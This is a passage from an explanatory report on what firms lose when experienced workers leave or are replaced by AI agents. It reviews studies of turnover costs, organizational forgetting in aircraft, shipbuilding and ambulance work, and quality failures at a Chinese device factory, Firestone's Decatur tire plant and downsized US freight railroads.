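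Their results on personnel policies are more useful to a firm planning cuts. After downsizing, fewer people resigned where policies tied employees to the organization or signalled fair treatment, and more resigned where the firm invested in career development, presumably because people with new skills and a clearer idea of their prospects find it easier to go elsewhere. This is a problem for firms adopting AI, because the companies with the best returns in Gartner's survey invested in skills, but a company that lays people off and trains the rest may lose some of those it trained to other employers.

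Who resigns matters for routines at least as much as how many people resign. REMI Network describes a study of about one million employees of a major retailer, which looked at when and why people left each store and how well they had performed. *When an employee leaves, will others follow?* (Advisory Board, 2023) reports that other employees tended to leave after both resignations and layoffs, and that high performers often responded differently from low performers. REMI Network also describes a possible snowball effect, in which one top performer's exit leads to others.

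Some employees who want to leave stay anyway. In research that Arzuaga and Gandolfi review, managers who had been through more layoffs felt less attached to their organization but also less able to leave it. Another study in the review found that employees' intention to leave had risen four months after a downsizing but had fallen by 16 months. Routines are therefore probably most at risk in the first year, which is also when a firm that has just replaced its clerks with an AI agent most needs the buyer and the warehouse supervisor to stay.

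### What happens when someone dies

Resignations and layoffs don't happen at random, which makes their effects hard to isolate. Jäger and Heining (2022), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, studied deaths instead. They used German social security records to find 33,786 full-time employees of small firms who died unexpectedly, all under 65 and with no hospital stay or long-term sick leave in the previous five years. They matched each one with an employee of the same age, sex, education and pay level at a similar firm where nobody died that year. Before the deaths, pay and employment moved in parallel at the two groups of firms, so later differences are very likely due to losing that one person.

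After an employee died, the remaining employees earned an average of €173 more the next year, a rise of about 0.6 percent, and were slightly more likely to stay. This is indirect evidence that employees are hard to replace, because a firm that could hire an equally good substitute the next day would have no reason to pay its other employees more. Jäger and Heining interpret the raises as firms competing harder to keep people who already know the work, because outsiders can't fully replace them.

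Hiring was slow too. Firms took on an average of 0.4 extra workers in the first year after a death, 0.22 in the second and 0.08 in the third. About a quarter of the extra hiring was in other occupations, which suggests that firms rearranged the work instead of just replacing the worker. Employment was back to normal by the second year.

The average combines two opposite effects, which fit the account of routines well. When someone in a highly specialized occupation died, colleagues in the same broad occupational group earned €322 more the next year, while colleagues in other groups earned €364 less. Those in the same group became more valuable because they could do some of the missing work, while the others became less valuable because their own jobs had depended on it. The estimates for managers point the same way, but they are too imprecise to rule out no effect.

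Whether the firm could find similar people nearby also mattered. After a specialist died, colleagues in the same occupational group gained about €440 where few local workers did that job and €111 where many did.

Jäger and Heining estimated the cost of these changes by fitting a model of how firms set pay and hire. It implies that replacing one employee costs about two years of that person's salary. Estimates from employer surveys, which cover recruitment and training, are usually about one month's pay. In the model, each additional hire costs more than the one before, so losing three people at once costs more than losing them one at a time.

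Jäger and Heining inferred the two-year figure from wages and hiring. They had no data on the firms' output or revenue, so they did not observe routines breaking or work going wrong. When they allowed for the possibility that colleagues earned more partly because they worked longer hours, the estimate fell to about one year's salary. The firms were also small, averaging 14 employees, and a death leaves no time for a handover.

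Kuhn and Yu (2019), in *How Costly is Turnover?*, studied nearly the opposite case, in which the firm and colleagues know in advance that someone is leaving. They used two years of daily sales figures from 118 menswear stores run by one company in China. Each store had a team of two to seven salespeople. The company laid off sales staff only when it closed a store, and anyone who resigned had to give two weeks' notice.

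A departure cost the company the equivalent of 63 days of one employee's wages. The cost was low because the company used the notice period to hire a replacement and had trained temporary staff to cover gaps, so only a quarter of departures left a store short-staffed. A 10 percent rise in turnover cost about as much as a 0.6 percent pay rise.

| Source of the estimate | Who left | Cost of one departure |
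|---|---|---|
| Employer surveys cited by Jäger and Heining | Employees in general | About one month's pay |
| Kuhn and Yu | Salespeople who gave two weeks' notice | About two months' pay |
| Jäger and Heining, allowing for longer hours | Employees who died unexpectedly | About one year's pay |
| Jäger and Heining, main estimate | Employees who died unexpectedly | About two years' pay |

Some of the difference must come from the jobs. Selling menswear takes less training than most of the German jobs did, since four in five workers in that sample had completed an apprenticeship. The rest probably comes from preparation, which a firm can control. A company that replaces a clerk with an AI agent chooses the date, so it could arrange a long handover and bring its costs closer to the lower ones in the table.

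Kuhn and Yu's results show two reasons why a handover might still disappoint. Team sales fell just before a departure, which they attribute to lower effort once people know that someone is leaving. If that happens when salespeople resign by choice, a clerk who is training their own AI replacement may do even less to help. Sales also fell after a new person joined, even one with experience in the company and the trade, because the team had to learn to work with them. A capable AI agent may not need to learn accounting, but the warehouse supervisor still has to learn when to trust its requests and what to do when one makes no sense.

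### Stores that went by the book

Turnover does much less harm in some workplaces than in others, even within one company. Ton and Huckman's *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (2008) followed the stores of a large US retail chain for 48 months. On average, stores with higher turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service. The effect depended on process conformance, which is how strictly managers hold employees to the company's prescribed way of doing each task. Turnover did pronounced damage in stores where managers tolerated deviations, but it didn't hurt performance where they enforced the standards.

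This is probably because a strict store's procedures contain the knowledge needed to run it, so a newcomer can learn it from them. In a lenient store, each employee develops their own way of working. Some of these ways may be better than the official one, but they are lost when the employee leaves.

Strictness therefore has a drawback that a study of turnover doesn't fully capture. The invoice clerk's phone call to the warehouse deviates from the half-page procedure, but it saves money. If a manager had banned the call, the clerk's departure would have cost the firm nothing more, because it would already have been overpaying. The best arrangement would be for the manager to notice the call, write it into the procedure, and then enforce the procedure.

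Strict managers may also be better managers in general, which would make their stores more resilient for other reasons. Ton and Huckman also limit their conclusion to work that depends on repeating known tasks. Paying invoices mostly fits this description, but handling a dispute with a supplier doesn't.

Later work suggests that procedures protect a workplace from turnover only up to a point. *Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019) examined 30 divisions of a single agency and found that, for tasks with detailed rules, performance was best at moderate turnover. Some turnover can help because new people may suit the job better than those who left, but every departure also disrupts the work. *Performance Costs and Benefits of Collective Turnover* estimated the two effects separately in two retail firms. One firm gained something from turnover and the other gained nothing, and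 in both the harm to performance was larger than any gain.

Layoffs can also weaken the discipline that makes turnover harmless. In Ton's study of the 260 stores, overworked employees followed processes less well. A firm that cuts staff because its procedures are excellent can then find that the remaining employees no longer have time to follow them. An AI agent doesn't skip steps because it is tired or a queue is building up, but the three clerks who deal with its rejected invoices still might.

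Ton and Huckman's result suggests that replacing staff with AI is safer where a firm has written procedures and its employees actually follow them. The manufacturer's written procedure for invoices leaves out the phone call, so an AI agent that followed it perfectly would pay the packaging supplier for full pallets every time. An executive who read the procedure might not notice the omission and conclude that the job was easy to hand over.

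Before replacing anyone, a firm can check how closely its written procedures match the work. It could take the last 200 invoices, work out what the written rules alone would have paid, and compare that with what the clerks paid. If 198 match, the procedure describes the job well. If 170 match, each of the other 30 reflects either a clerk's mistake or something the clerks know that the firm has not written down, and the quickest way to tell which is to ask them. Kuhn and Yu's finding about effort before a departure is a good reason to ask before announcing layoffs. The clerks' answers will go out of date as suppliers and products change, so the firm will need to ask again.

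## How fast organizations forget

If the manufacturer writes down what its clerks say they know about invoices and then lets them go, those notes will go out of date, and whatever nobody thought to ask about will gradually be forgotten. If this takes decades, a firm that regrets replacing its staff can hire again and carry on roughly where it left off, but if it takes a year or two, the firm will have to pay to learn the job again.

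Organizational forgetting is the loss over time of an organization's productive knowledge. It happens when employees forget or leave, and when routines lapse because nobody practises them. The best-known measurements come from aircraft and ship production, where manufacturers record how much labour goes into each unit. That work is very different from the work of an accounts department, and the researchers disagree, so it matters how they got their figures.

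### The learning curve, with and without forgetting

A learning curve is the fall in cost per unit as a producer gains experience. T. P. Wright described one for aircraft in 1936. According to Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), Wright's estimates led engineers to adopt the "20 percent learning curve", in which each doubling of total output cuts the labour per unit by a fifth. The formula is:

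L = A × E^(−b)

L is the labour per unit, A is the labour for the first unit, E is the producer's experience in units built so far, and b sets how steeply the curve falls. Each doubling of E cuts labour per unit by a share of 1 − 2^(−b), so a saving of 20 percent means that b is about 0.32. At that rate, if the first unit takes 1,000 hours, the second takes 800, the fourth 640 and the eighth 512.

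Experience never shrinks in this formula. A plant could close for ten years and restart at the same cost. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple removed that assumption in a 1990 study of wartime shipyards, and later researchers have often used their version:

E_t = r × E_(t−1) + q_(t−1)

Experience in each period equals the previous period's experience times the retention rate, r, plus the previous period's output, q. The retention rate is the share of accumulated experience that still counts after one period, usually a month or a year. If r is 1, this is the ordinary learning curve.

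Suppose a plant retains 60 percent of its experience each year and builds 40 units a year. Its experience settles at 100 units, because each year it loses 40 and adds 40. If the plant then stands idle for two years, its experience falls to 36 units. If each doubling of experience cuts the hours per unit by 20 percent, the next unit takes 0.36^(−0.32) times as long as before, or about 39 percent longer. A unit that took 1,000 hours before the shutdown would take about 1,390 after it.

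| When | Experience | Hours per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Before the stop | 100 | 1,000 |
| At the restart | 36 | 1,389 |
| One year after the restart | 62 | 1,169 |
| Two years after | 77 | 1,088 |
| Three years after | 86 | 1,049 |

The extra labour over the whole recovery is between half and three-quarters of a normal year's labour, depending on how soon each year's output starts to count. The stop saved two years of wages, so relearning offsets roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the saving.

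### Lockheed's TriStar

Forgetting is hard to detect while output is steady. Before its two idle years, the plant in the example looks like a plant with nothing left to learn. Benkard notes that smooth production data might fit a 20 percent learning curve without forgetting as well as a 25 percent curve with some forgetting.

The Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner, is a better test because its output was uneven. Lockheed built 250 between 1970 and 1984, with yearly output ranging from 4 to 42, and gave Benkard the hours of direct labour for nearly every plane. For the first 112 planes, the hours fell along an ordinary learning curve. Plane 112, in the fifth year of production, took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first plane. The hours then rose to a second peak at plane 181, which Lockheed finished in March 1980.

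An ordinary learning curve can't bend upwards like this. When Benkard added forgetting to the formula, the unexplained variation fell by more than three-quarters. The estimated retention rate was 0.96 a month, so about 61 percent of the experience Lockheed had at the start of a year remained at the end. Other versions of the model gave lower figures, down to about 51 percent.

Benkard also estimated a steeper learning curve than Wright, with labour falling by about 36 percent per doubling of experience. When the curve is steeper, forgetting adds more labour. If both of Benkard's estimates are used in the formula, two idle years would raise the labour per plane by about 85 percent, compared with 39 percent in the example. That is an extrapolation, since Lockheed never stopped production completely.

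Benkard offers a plausible explanation for the lost experience. Aircraft makers usually lay people off when production falls and often can't get the same people back when it recovers, so they have to train new ones. Union rules made the disruption worse. Senior workers could claim better jobs as they opened up and take the jobs of junior colleagues in a layoff. A single opening could move as many as ten people into different jobs.

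That makes the TriStar a poor guide to firms where layoffs don't move the remaining workers into different jobs. Benkard also had no data on individual workers. The model includes only planes and dates, so the link to layoffs is an interpretation.

Some of the extra hours came from a change in the product. In 1978 Lockheed began to build a version with a shorter fuselage in the same plants. The two versions looked much alike, but Benkard estimated that only about 70 percent of the experience with one counted for the other. The first of the new planes took about 25 percent more labour than the standard version would have.

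Benkard also calculated how many hours each plane would have taken under other production schedules. If Lockheed had built a single version at 20 planes a year, the average plane would have taken about 374,000 hours. At 40 a year, it would have taken about 325,000, or 13 percent less, for the same total number of planes, because faster production leaves less time to forget between planes.

### Strikes and missing parts

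Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argue that researchers have overstated the role of forgetting by leaving out other causes of high costs and blaming forgetting for them. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked as economists at McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed's competitor, where they analysed the costs of the MD-80 airliner.

*Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a model that accounts for three causes of extra labor hours besides forgetting. Parts arrive late, workers strike, and airlines with grounded aircraft demand spare parts, which the manufacturer may have to take from unfinished planes. A crew that waits for a door or has to install a component twice uses more hours, even if it has forgotten nothing. The model closely tracked the actual costs of the MD-80, even in a period when costs rose as production sped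 up.

They then applied the model to the TriStar and again found a smaller role for forgetting. But they didn't have Lockheed's records of parts shortages and used a substitute measure, which weakens their case on the plane at the centre of the dispute.

Both explanations fit the timing, because TriStar hours peaked when output was high after a long slump. By then Lockheed would have lost experience and been training new people. Parts shortages are also most likely during a rapid expansion, because suppliers have to speed up too. Without Lockheed's parts records, it is hard to say how much of the peak each caused.

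Strikes are a less convincing explanation for the TriStar. Benkard had already examined a strike in the last three months of 1977, when Lockheed was building few planes anyway. Hours peaked more than two years later, and variables for the strike added nothing to the model.

Kleiner and colleagues also used strikes as a natural experiment. If organizations forget quickly, a plant should be much less efficient when its workers return. At both companies, costs rose slightly around the strikes and soon went back to their usual level. Supervisors and managers had stayed and taken over jobs on the production line, so the plants kept people who knew the work.

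This is good evidence that a plant can get through a short interruption, but weaker evidence about layoffs, because laid-off workers often don't come back as strikers do. The finding also depends on supervisors who could do the work themselves. By 1990, firms were aiming most of their cuts at office staff, and a firm that dismisses both its clerks and their manager has no such supervisor left.

### The Liberty ships

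Liberty ships were standardized cargo ships that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War. In the 1990 study, Argote, Beckman and Epple estimated that the shipyards retained only about 75 to 85 percent of their experience each month. At that rate, between 3 and 14 percent would be left after a year. They found that the yards' hiring and firing had no significant effect on changes in productivity. This was puzzling because departing workers are the most obvious way for a shipyard to lose knowledge.

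Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-estimated forgetting with better data from the National Archives. The new estimates were much smaller than the earlier ones and "may well be zero". The archive data let Thompson control for the mix of products. When a yard switches to a ship that takes more work, its output per worker drops, and a researcher who doesn't know about the switch could mistake the drop for forgetting.

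Forgetting could matter even at a rate much lower than the 1990 estimates. A yard that lost 3 percent of its experience a month, a fifth of the lowest loss in that study, would lose about 31 percent in a year.

It is also unclear how much the shipbuilders had learned in the first place. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, examined Calship, one of the largest yards in the programme, where output per worker had grown substantially. Much of that growth coincided with increases in machinery per worker. It also coincided with a decline in ship quality, as ships became more likely to develop serious fractures that endangered their crews.

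If machinery and corner-cutting account for part of the fall in hours, then experience contributed less than the learning curve implied, and losing it would do less harm, since a yard keeps its cranes when it lays off workers. The fractures are also a reason to distrust hours per unit as a measure of how well anyone does a job. If a manufacturer hands its invoices to an AI agent, the hours per invoice will fall sharply whether or not the agent pays the packaging supplier correctly.

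### A plant with no measurable forgetting

*Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment* (Egelman, Epple and colleagues, 2013) found no organizational forgetting, although Argote and Epple, who had helped to introduce the idea, both worked on the study. It analysed 461 weeks of data, from 2001 to 2011, from a US-owned factory in a developing country that made high-technology hardware components. The factory learned from experience, with each doubling of total output to date allowing the same workforce to produce 22 percent more. The estimated weekly retention rate was 1.001, with a standard error of 0.002, where a rate of 1 means that no knowledge is lost.

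This near-zero estimate of knowledge loss is fairly precise. The data are compatible with a loss of up to about 15 percent a year, but not with Lockheed's 39 percent, which would mean a weekly retention rate of about 0.991.

Egelman and colleagues suggest that the factory kept what it learned partly by building it into equipment and procedures. Engineers used their experience with early products to develop faster and more flexible ways to test later ones, and testing equipment stays when a tester resigns. The evidence for this explanation comes mainly from interviews and observation at the factory. When the researchers checked whether productivity changed after the new testing equipment arrived, they found no significant effect.

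The factory's growth may matter just as much. Its weekly output grew more than sixteenfold over the period and its workforce fivefold, so it had no long slump in which knowledge could lapse. The study is evidence that forgetting is not inevitable, but it can't show what would have happened if the company had dismissed half its staff.

### People who leave and people out of practice

All of these studies treat a company's experience as a single stock, so they can't separate knowledge that left with departing workers from knowledge that faded in the people who stayed. The two losses have different remedies. A firm can reduce departures with better pay or by avoiding layoffs, and fading with practice and refresher courses.

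*Forgetting and the Learning Curve* (Bailey, 1989) measured only how skills fade, in a laboratory experiment. Paid volunteers spent four to eight hours learning to assemble and dismantle a mechanical device, then repeated the task up to 114 days later. They forgot procedures, such as a sequence of steps, but hardly forgot continuous skills, the kind used in riding a bicycle. How much they forgot depended on how much they had learned and how long they had been away. Checking an invoice is a procedure, so it is the kind of skill people forget.

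Comparing the effects of fading skills and staff departures requires records of who did what. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) uses such records for ambulance crews in Mississippi. It reconstructs each paramedic's history from about 613,000 trauma calls between 1991 and 2005, and measures performance by the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. Dispatchers sent whichever ambulance was near and free, so the hardest cases didn't systematically go to the most experienced crews, a bias that is hard to avoid in most workplaces.

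Ambulance companies retained about 70 percent of their experience from one quarter to the next, or roughly 25 percent over a full year, when each company's experience was treated as a single stock. Individual histories made it possible to separate paramedics who stayed from those who left. Paramedics who stayed retained 77 percent of their experience each quarter, while only 37 percent of the experience of those who had left still counted for the company a quarter later.

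After a year, about 35 percent of a paramedic's earlier experience still counts if they have stayed, compared with 2 percent if they have left. David and Brachet calculated that when a typical paramedic leaves and a complete novice takes over, turnover accounts for about 62 percent of the forgetting and fading skills for the rest.

Their results suggest why hiring and firing had no visible effect in the 1990 study of the Liberty ships. A company that replaces its best paramedic has the same turnover rate as one that replaces a recent recruit, but it loses far more experience. When David and Brachet added hiring and separation rates to their own model, the rates made almost no difference once they compared each area only with itself over time, even though turnover was the larger cause of forgetting in the same data. The shipyard result therefore doesn't show that departures were harmless.

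Fast forgetting can do little harm if experience added little to performance. Ambulance crews improved only slightly with practice. David and Brachet's estimates imply that a paramedic who kept only a quarter of their experience would take about 5 percent longer per call, or nearly two minutes. Two minutes can matter a lot to a trauma patient, but a 5 percent slowdown would be tolerable in most office jobs. To judge the harm, a firm needs to know both how quickly it forgets and how much experience improved its work.

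### How fast, and why

The estimates of speed differ so much that an average would mean little.

| Study | Work | Retention rate | Left after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple | Liberty ships | 75–85% a month | 3–14% |
| Thompson | Liberty ships, archive records | Well above the 1990 estimates, possibly 100% | Possibly 100% |
| Benkard | TriStar airliners | 96% a month | 61% |
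| David and Brachet | Ambulance calls | 70% a quarter | 24% |
| Egelman and colleagues | Hardware components | 100% a week | 100% |

Pizza franchises may forget even faster. Eric Darr, Argote and Epple estimated in 1995 that the franchises kept less than half of their knowledge from one month to the next.

Organizations do seem to forget in some kinds of work, but there is no standard rate that a firm could apply to itself. Egelman and colleagues list six earlier studies that found significant forgetting and two that found little or none. That count probably overstates the evidence for forgetting, because some of the six may have left out important variables, as Kleiner and colleagues say of the aircraft research. Better data lowered the estimated rate of forgetting for the Liberty ships, and extra variables lowered it for aircraft, so the true rates in manufacturing are probably towards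 the slower end of the table.

The evidence on causes is thinner because only the ambulance study could follow individuals. That study suggests that departures do more damage than lack of practice. The strike evidence fits, since costs recovered quickly at plants where the same people came back. Benkard noted that the industries where researchers had found forgetting by 2000 were all labour-intensive, with high turnover and much of the learning in individual workers. The hardware factory is a reasonable contrast, because engineers there had put some of what they learned into machines and procedures. None of these studies covers invoice clerks, programmers or customer service staff.

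### What an AI agent retains

Neither formula fits AI substitution well, because both assume that whoever does the work also learns from it. If the manufacturer uses an agent to process its invoices, its experience in the formula would keep growing with each invoice, but whether the firm learns anything depends on how the builders set up the agent.

David and Brachet's model includes the value of a newcomer's recent experience relative to a veteran's. Their estimate for new paramedics was too imprecise to distinguish from 1, the value at which a newcomer's calls count as much as a veteran's. The value would be 0 for an AI agent that starts each invoice with no record of earlier ones, however many it had processed. It could be well above 1 if the agent's builders store each correction and apply it in all of the firm's offices, because normally only the clerk who makes a mistake learns from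 it.

Stored corrections should also last, because they stay when people resign, as the testing machines did at the hardware factory. *Organizational Memory Loss*, a blog post, argues that organizations write down their lessons but nobody looks at them before starting the next project. An agent can search everything on file before each task, which overworked employees who survive a layoff will hardly ever do. AI could plausibly slow the loss of written knowledge a good deal.

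Old records can still mislead. If the packaging supplier changes its delivery company and the partial deliveries stop, a stored rule to question its bills will cause needless disputes until someone notices. A clerk who phones the warehouse every week would have learned of the change on one of those calls. The firm may also lose know-how when it changes the software. On the TriStar, about 30 percent of the experience failed to carry over between two similar planes. The forgetting studies offer no estimate of how much of an agent's setup carries over when its vendor replaces the underlying model.

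Knowledge that nobody wrote down is easier to lose. A clerk's sense that a bill from an unfamiliar company looks odd leaves with the clerk, and if invoices are anything like ambulance calls, very little of that experience still helps the firm a year later. The loss does no harm as long as the agent copes without it. It becomes a problem when the firm hires people again for work it had handed to AI. The new clerks would have the agent's records to help them, which is more than Lockheed's recruits had, but they would have to learn the unrecorded part from scratch.

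Organizations can limit that loss by having a few people keep doing some of the work. The earlier example assumed a 60 percent retention rate and a 20 percent learning curve. On those assumptions, people who take the work back after an agent has done all of it for two years would need 39 percent more labour per unit than before. If they had kept doing a quarter of the work, they would need 23 percent more. After five years, the increases would be 128 percent without practice and 46 percent with it. These figures assume that the same people stay and that they handle ordinary cases as well as the unusual ones the agent rejects. Whether people who work beside AI keep their skills is a separate problem.

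Practice helps rather little in the first two years, when a firm is most likely to find out that its agent can't do the job. Keeping experienced staff longer would probably help more. In the ambulance data, a company kept 77 percent of the experience of people who stayed for another quarter and 37 percent of the experience of those who left. Benkard similarly suggested, based on the TriStar, that a firm may benefit from avoiding layoffs even when its workers temporarily have too little to do.

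## Defects and accidents when experienced workers are replaced

The studies of forgetting mostly measured speed, which can miss a drop in quality, as the fractures in the Liberty ships suggest. To find out whether quality suffers when newcomers replace experienced workers, researchers need records of how products perform in use, which companies rarely share.

### Devices built the week after payday

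Moon, Loyalka and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover*, used such records from a large, unnamed consumer technology company. They traced nearly 50 million premium mobile devices, built at a factory in China between September 2014 and June 2015, to the assembly line and week of production. They then counted the devices that needed a repair or replacement before July 2019, so every device had at least four years in which to fail.

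After each stage of assembly, a worker put the device into a test fixture that signalled pass or fail, and only devices that passed moved on. Moon and colleagues therefore counted field failures, which are defects that appear once the product is in use. The fixtures don't catch these defects because the device still works when it is tested. A solder joint may hold that day but give way after the owner has dropped the device a few times. A battery that sits slightly out of place may supply power unevenly and wear out the screen over months.

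Almost all of the workers who left had resigned, since Chinese rules on severance pay make dismissals rare. The factory hired replacements, and the lines kept fairly steady crews of about 300 people, so the study is about replacement rather than smaller crews.

On average, 5.1 percent of a line's workers quit each week. The factory paid wages once a month, and workers who had decided to leave waited to be paid, so 2.9 percent quit in the week before the pay week and 9.3 percent in the week after it. Devices made in the high-turnover weeks just after payday were 10.2 percent more likely to fail in the field than devices made in the low-turnover weeks just before it.

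That is a relative difference, so if 5 in 100 devices from a good week failed, about 5.5 in 100 from a bad week would. These figures are only illustrative, because the company kept the true failure rate secret. Customers could not notice such a gap, and the company had not noticed it either, although it monitored quality closely. Still, the 2022 journal version of *The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover* puts the associated costs at hundreds of millions of dollars across tens of millions of expensive devices.

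### What payday can prove

Comparing lines that lost many workers with lines that lost few would be unreliable, because a bad supervisor might both drive people away and let sloppy work through. The line would then have many resignations and many failures even if the resignations didn't cause the failures.

Moon and colleagues got around this by using payday as an instrumental variable, which changes the suspected cause (here resignations) but has no other way of affecting the outcome (here failures). The calendar sets payday, regardless of how well a line is working. Turnover was 5.4 percentage points higher in the weeks after payday than in other weeks. Moon and colleagues estimated how much higher the failure rate was in those weeks, allowing for the month and, in some versions, for output per worker and the order backlog. Dividing the extra failures by the extra resignations gave an increase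 in failures of 0.74 to 0.79 percent for each percentage point of weekly turnover.

At the average turnover of a post-payday week, this makes failures 7.1 to 7.6 percent more common than if nobody had quit. The effect explains only about half of the monthly cycle. Turnover differed by 6.4 percentage points between the best and worst weeks, which at the estimated rate would raise failures by about 5 percent, but the actual difference was 10.2 percent. Part of the rest may come from recruits who were still learning two weeks after payday but had settled in by the next payday. A count of each week's resignations would not capture their effect.

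The method fails if payday affects the work other than through turnover. Workers who have just been paid might sleep or concentrate less, for example. To check, Moon and colleagues dropped the weeks after payday. In the remaining weeks, lines that lost more workers still built devices that failed more often, by 0.21 to 0.44 percent per percentage point of turnover. The link also held when they compared lines only with other lines in the same week. All the lines drew on the same supply of parts, so a bad batch is an unlikely explanation.

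This second estimate is about a quarter to a little over half the size of the main one. Perhaps payday does affect the work directly. Or perhaps departures do more damage per person when many happen at once, because experienced colleagues can't cover for that many newcomers. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, but the second would be bad news for firms that hand a whole team's work to an AI agent on one date.

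The extra failures probably had causes besides inexperience. When someone left a critical station, the factory moved an experienced worker there and filled that worker's old job with someone else. One resignation could leave several people doing unfamiliar jobs, as openings did at Lockheed. Supervisors also had to spend time on the recruits.

Overwork mattered much less than turnover at this factory. A 50 percent rise in output per worker raised the failure rate by 0.4 to 0.9 percent, about as much as one extra resignation per hundred workers. Learning had a larger effect than overwork. In versions of the model with a steady learning trend, failures fell by 0.7 to 0.8 percent a week as the factory gained experience, while post-payday turnover raised them by 5.1 to 5.8 percent. Turnover therefore offset about seven weeks of learning for devices built in the week after payday.

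These results seem to conflict with Ton and Huckman's finding that turnover did no harm in shops where managers enforced the company's procedures, since few workplaces are stricter than an electronics line that tests every unit at every stage. The findings probably differ because the researchers measured different things. A shop's profit margins and customer service wouldn't reflect a fault that takes three years to appear. Procedures and tests can protect a firm against the errors they were written to catch, but the factory's weren't written to catch a slightly crooked battery.

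### Firestone's Decatur plant

In August 2000, Firestone and Ford recalled 14.4 million tires. Most of those still on the road were fitted to Ford Explorers. The tread could suddenly separate from the steel belts, and the tire would burst. The US road-safety regulator linked the Firestone tires under investigation to 271 deaths. The plant in Decatur, Illinois, had a much higher rate of claims than the others and had been through a bitter labour dispute several years earlier.

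In January 1994, Firestone demanded that workers accept 12-hour shifts rotating between day and night and 30 percent lower pay for new hires. The contract expired in April, the workers went on strike in July, and the company began hiring replacements almost immediately. By May 1995 the plant had 1,048 replacement workers and 371 permanent employees. The union then called off the strike, but Firestone took strikers back only as it needed them, and the two sides didn't agree on a contract until December 1996.

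Krueger and Mas (2002), in *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations*, examined whether the dispute had contributed to the defects. They used three sources of data. The first was Firestone's records of claims for damage and injury, which companies normally keep private but which had become public through lawsuits and congressional hearings. The second was complaints to the regulator, which covered injuries and deaths, though many were incomplete. The third was about 100 laboratory tests in which Firestone had run tires faster and faster until they burst.

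They compared Decatur with the two other plants that made most of the same-size tires. The plant in Wilson, North Carolina, had no union. The one in Joliette, Quebec, had a six-month strike but didn't hire replacements, because Quebec law forbids it.

Tires that Decatur produced from 1994 to 1996 made up 9 percent of the tires of that size that Firestone made in the 1990s, but about half of those that failed. Four years after production, they were at least 15 times as likely to have led to a claim as tires from the other plants. The dispute may not explain the whole gap, since Decatur's 1993 tires already had about twice the claims rate of the others. Krueger and Mas therefore compared the change at Decatur during the dispute with the change at the other plants, adjusting for the number, age and type of tires, and found that the dispute was associated with about 4.4 times as many claims.

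In laboratory tests, too, the median tire from Decatur's dispute years burst after a shorter distance than three-quarters of the tires from other plants, or from Decatur afterwards. Every tire was tested at the same temperature, speed, load and air pressure, so the results are evidence against blaming the Explorer's design, Ford's advice on tire pressure or the heat of the south-western states. Yet all the tires met the standard for their speed rating. As with the mobile devices, products that would wear out early still passed.

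### Conflict and mixed crews

The tires that drew the most complaints were not made in the months when replacements did most of the work, so inexperience alone does not explain the defects.

| When workers built the tires | Who was in the plant | Complaints, relative to output |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 1994 | The experienced workforce, facing demands for concessions | High |
| Late 1994 to early 1995 | Mostly replacements, with managers and some workers who had crossed the picket line | Fairly low |
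| Late 1995 to mid-1996 | Replacements and returning strikers side by side | Highest |

The first peak came before Firestone had hired any replacements. People who had built tires for years were building worse ones after the company changed how it treated them. Krueger and Mas suggest that friction between workers, supervisors and inspectors lowered the quality of the work, which could happen without sabotage. Building a tire took 29 steps, and much of the work was done by hand. A worker who feels cheated might use a strip of rubber that is a little too old, or not tell the next person that something looks wrong.

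The second peak suggests that mixing the crews also did damage. The union had posted the names of people who crossed the picket line under the title "Hall of Shame", and many of them now worked next to people who had read it. According to a union document, managers also gave returning strikers the hardest jobs on the worst machines instead of the jobs they had held for up to 30 years. If that is right, some of the most experienced people in the plant were doing work they didn't know well, and their inexperience with it contributed to the second peak.

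The replacements may have built worse tires in ways that don't show up in the timing of complaints. A retired worker said that it takes two years to become a good tire builder, and few of the replacements had been there that long by mid-1996. Krueger and Mas also suggest that the plant may have become less careful about scrapping bad tires in the second half of 1995. If inspectors had caught most of the new workers' mistakes until then, complaints would have been low at first even if the work was poor.

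The evidence for the monthly pattern has some weaknesses. Krueger and Mas had only annual production figures, so they had to estimate how many tires the plant made each month. A former president of the local union has denied that large numbers of strikers and replacements ever worked together, though the labour federation's own press releases from 1996 contradict this. Fatigue from the 12-hour shifts could also have caused defects. But the claims data show the same two peaks, and one of them came before Firestone introduced those shifts, so fatigue from them can't explain it.

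The bigger limitation is that the evidence comes from one plant in one dispute. Krueger and Mas call it circumstantial, and say that some unknown factor could have arisen at Decatur in 1994 and disappeared after 1996. The case also came to light because the tires failed. An equally bitter strike at a plant that made good tires wouldn't have led to a recall, hearings or public documents, so nobody knows how often labour conflict causes no such damage. The study of strikes at the aircraft makers found little lasting harm, but it measured costs, not defects.

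Krueger and Mas also estimated the deaths, using records of 67 fatal accidents involving tires of this size that failed before 2000. Using their model, they calculated that about 35 fewer accidents would have happened if Decatur's dispute-era tires had failed at the rate expected without the dispute. At 1.3 deaths per accident, that is about 46 deaths. The estimate depends on a small number of accidents, so it could be much too high or too low.

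The company's share of the cost also came late. In the four months after the recall, Bridgestone/Firestone's market value fell from $16.7 billion to $7.5 billion. Neither an event study of the 1994 strike nor a comparison of profits two years later would have included that loss.

In the Chinese menswear stores, sales fell once a team knew that someone was leaving. The first peak in defects at Decatur suggests that quality can also fall as soon as employees learn what the company wants from them, before any replacement starts work.

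### Freight railroads with fewer people

Unlike the device factory and the tire plant, which kept their lines staffed, the big US freight railroads ran a safety-critical service with far fewer people. According to *Freight Rail* (2022), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, the seven largest cut their combined workforce by about 28 percent between 2011 and 2021, from nearly 159,000 to just under 115,000. Six of them said they had adopted "precision-scheduled railroading", a strategy that in practice meant fewer staff, less equipment and longer trains.

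Freight traffic, measured in tons times distance, also fell by about 11 percent over the decade, so the workforce shrank by about 19 percent relative to traffic. The deepest cut, almost 40 percent, was among the people who maintain locomotives and railcars.

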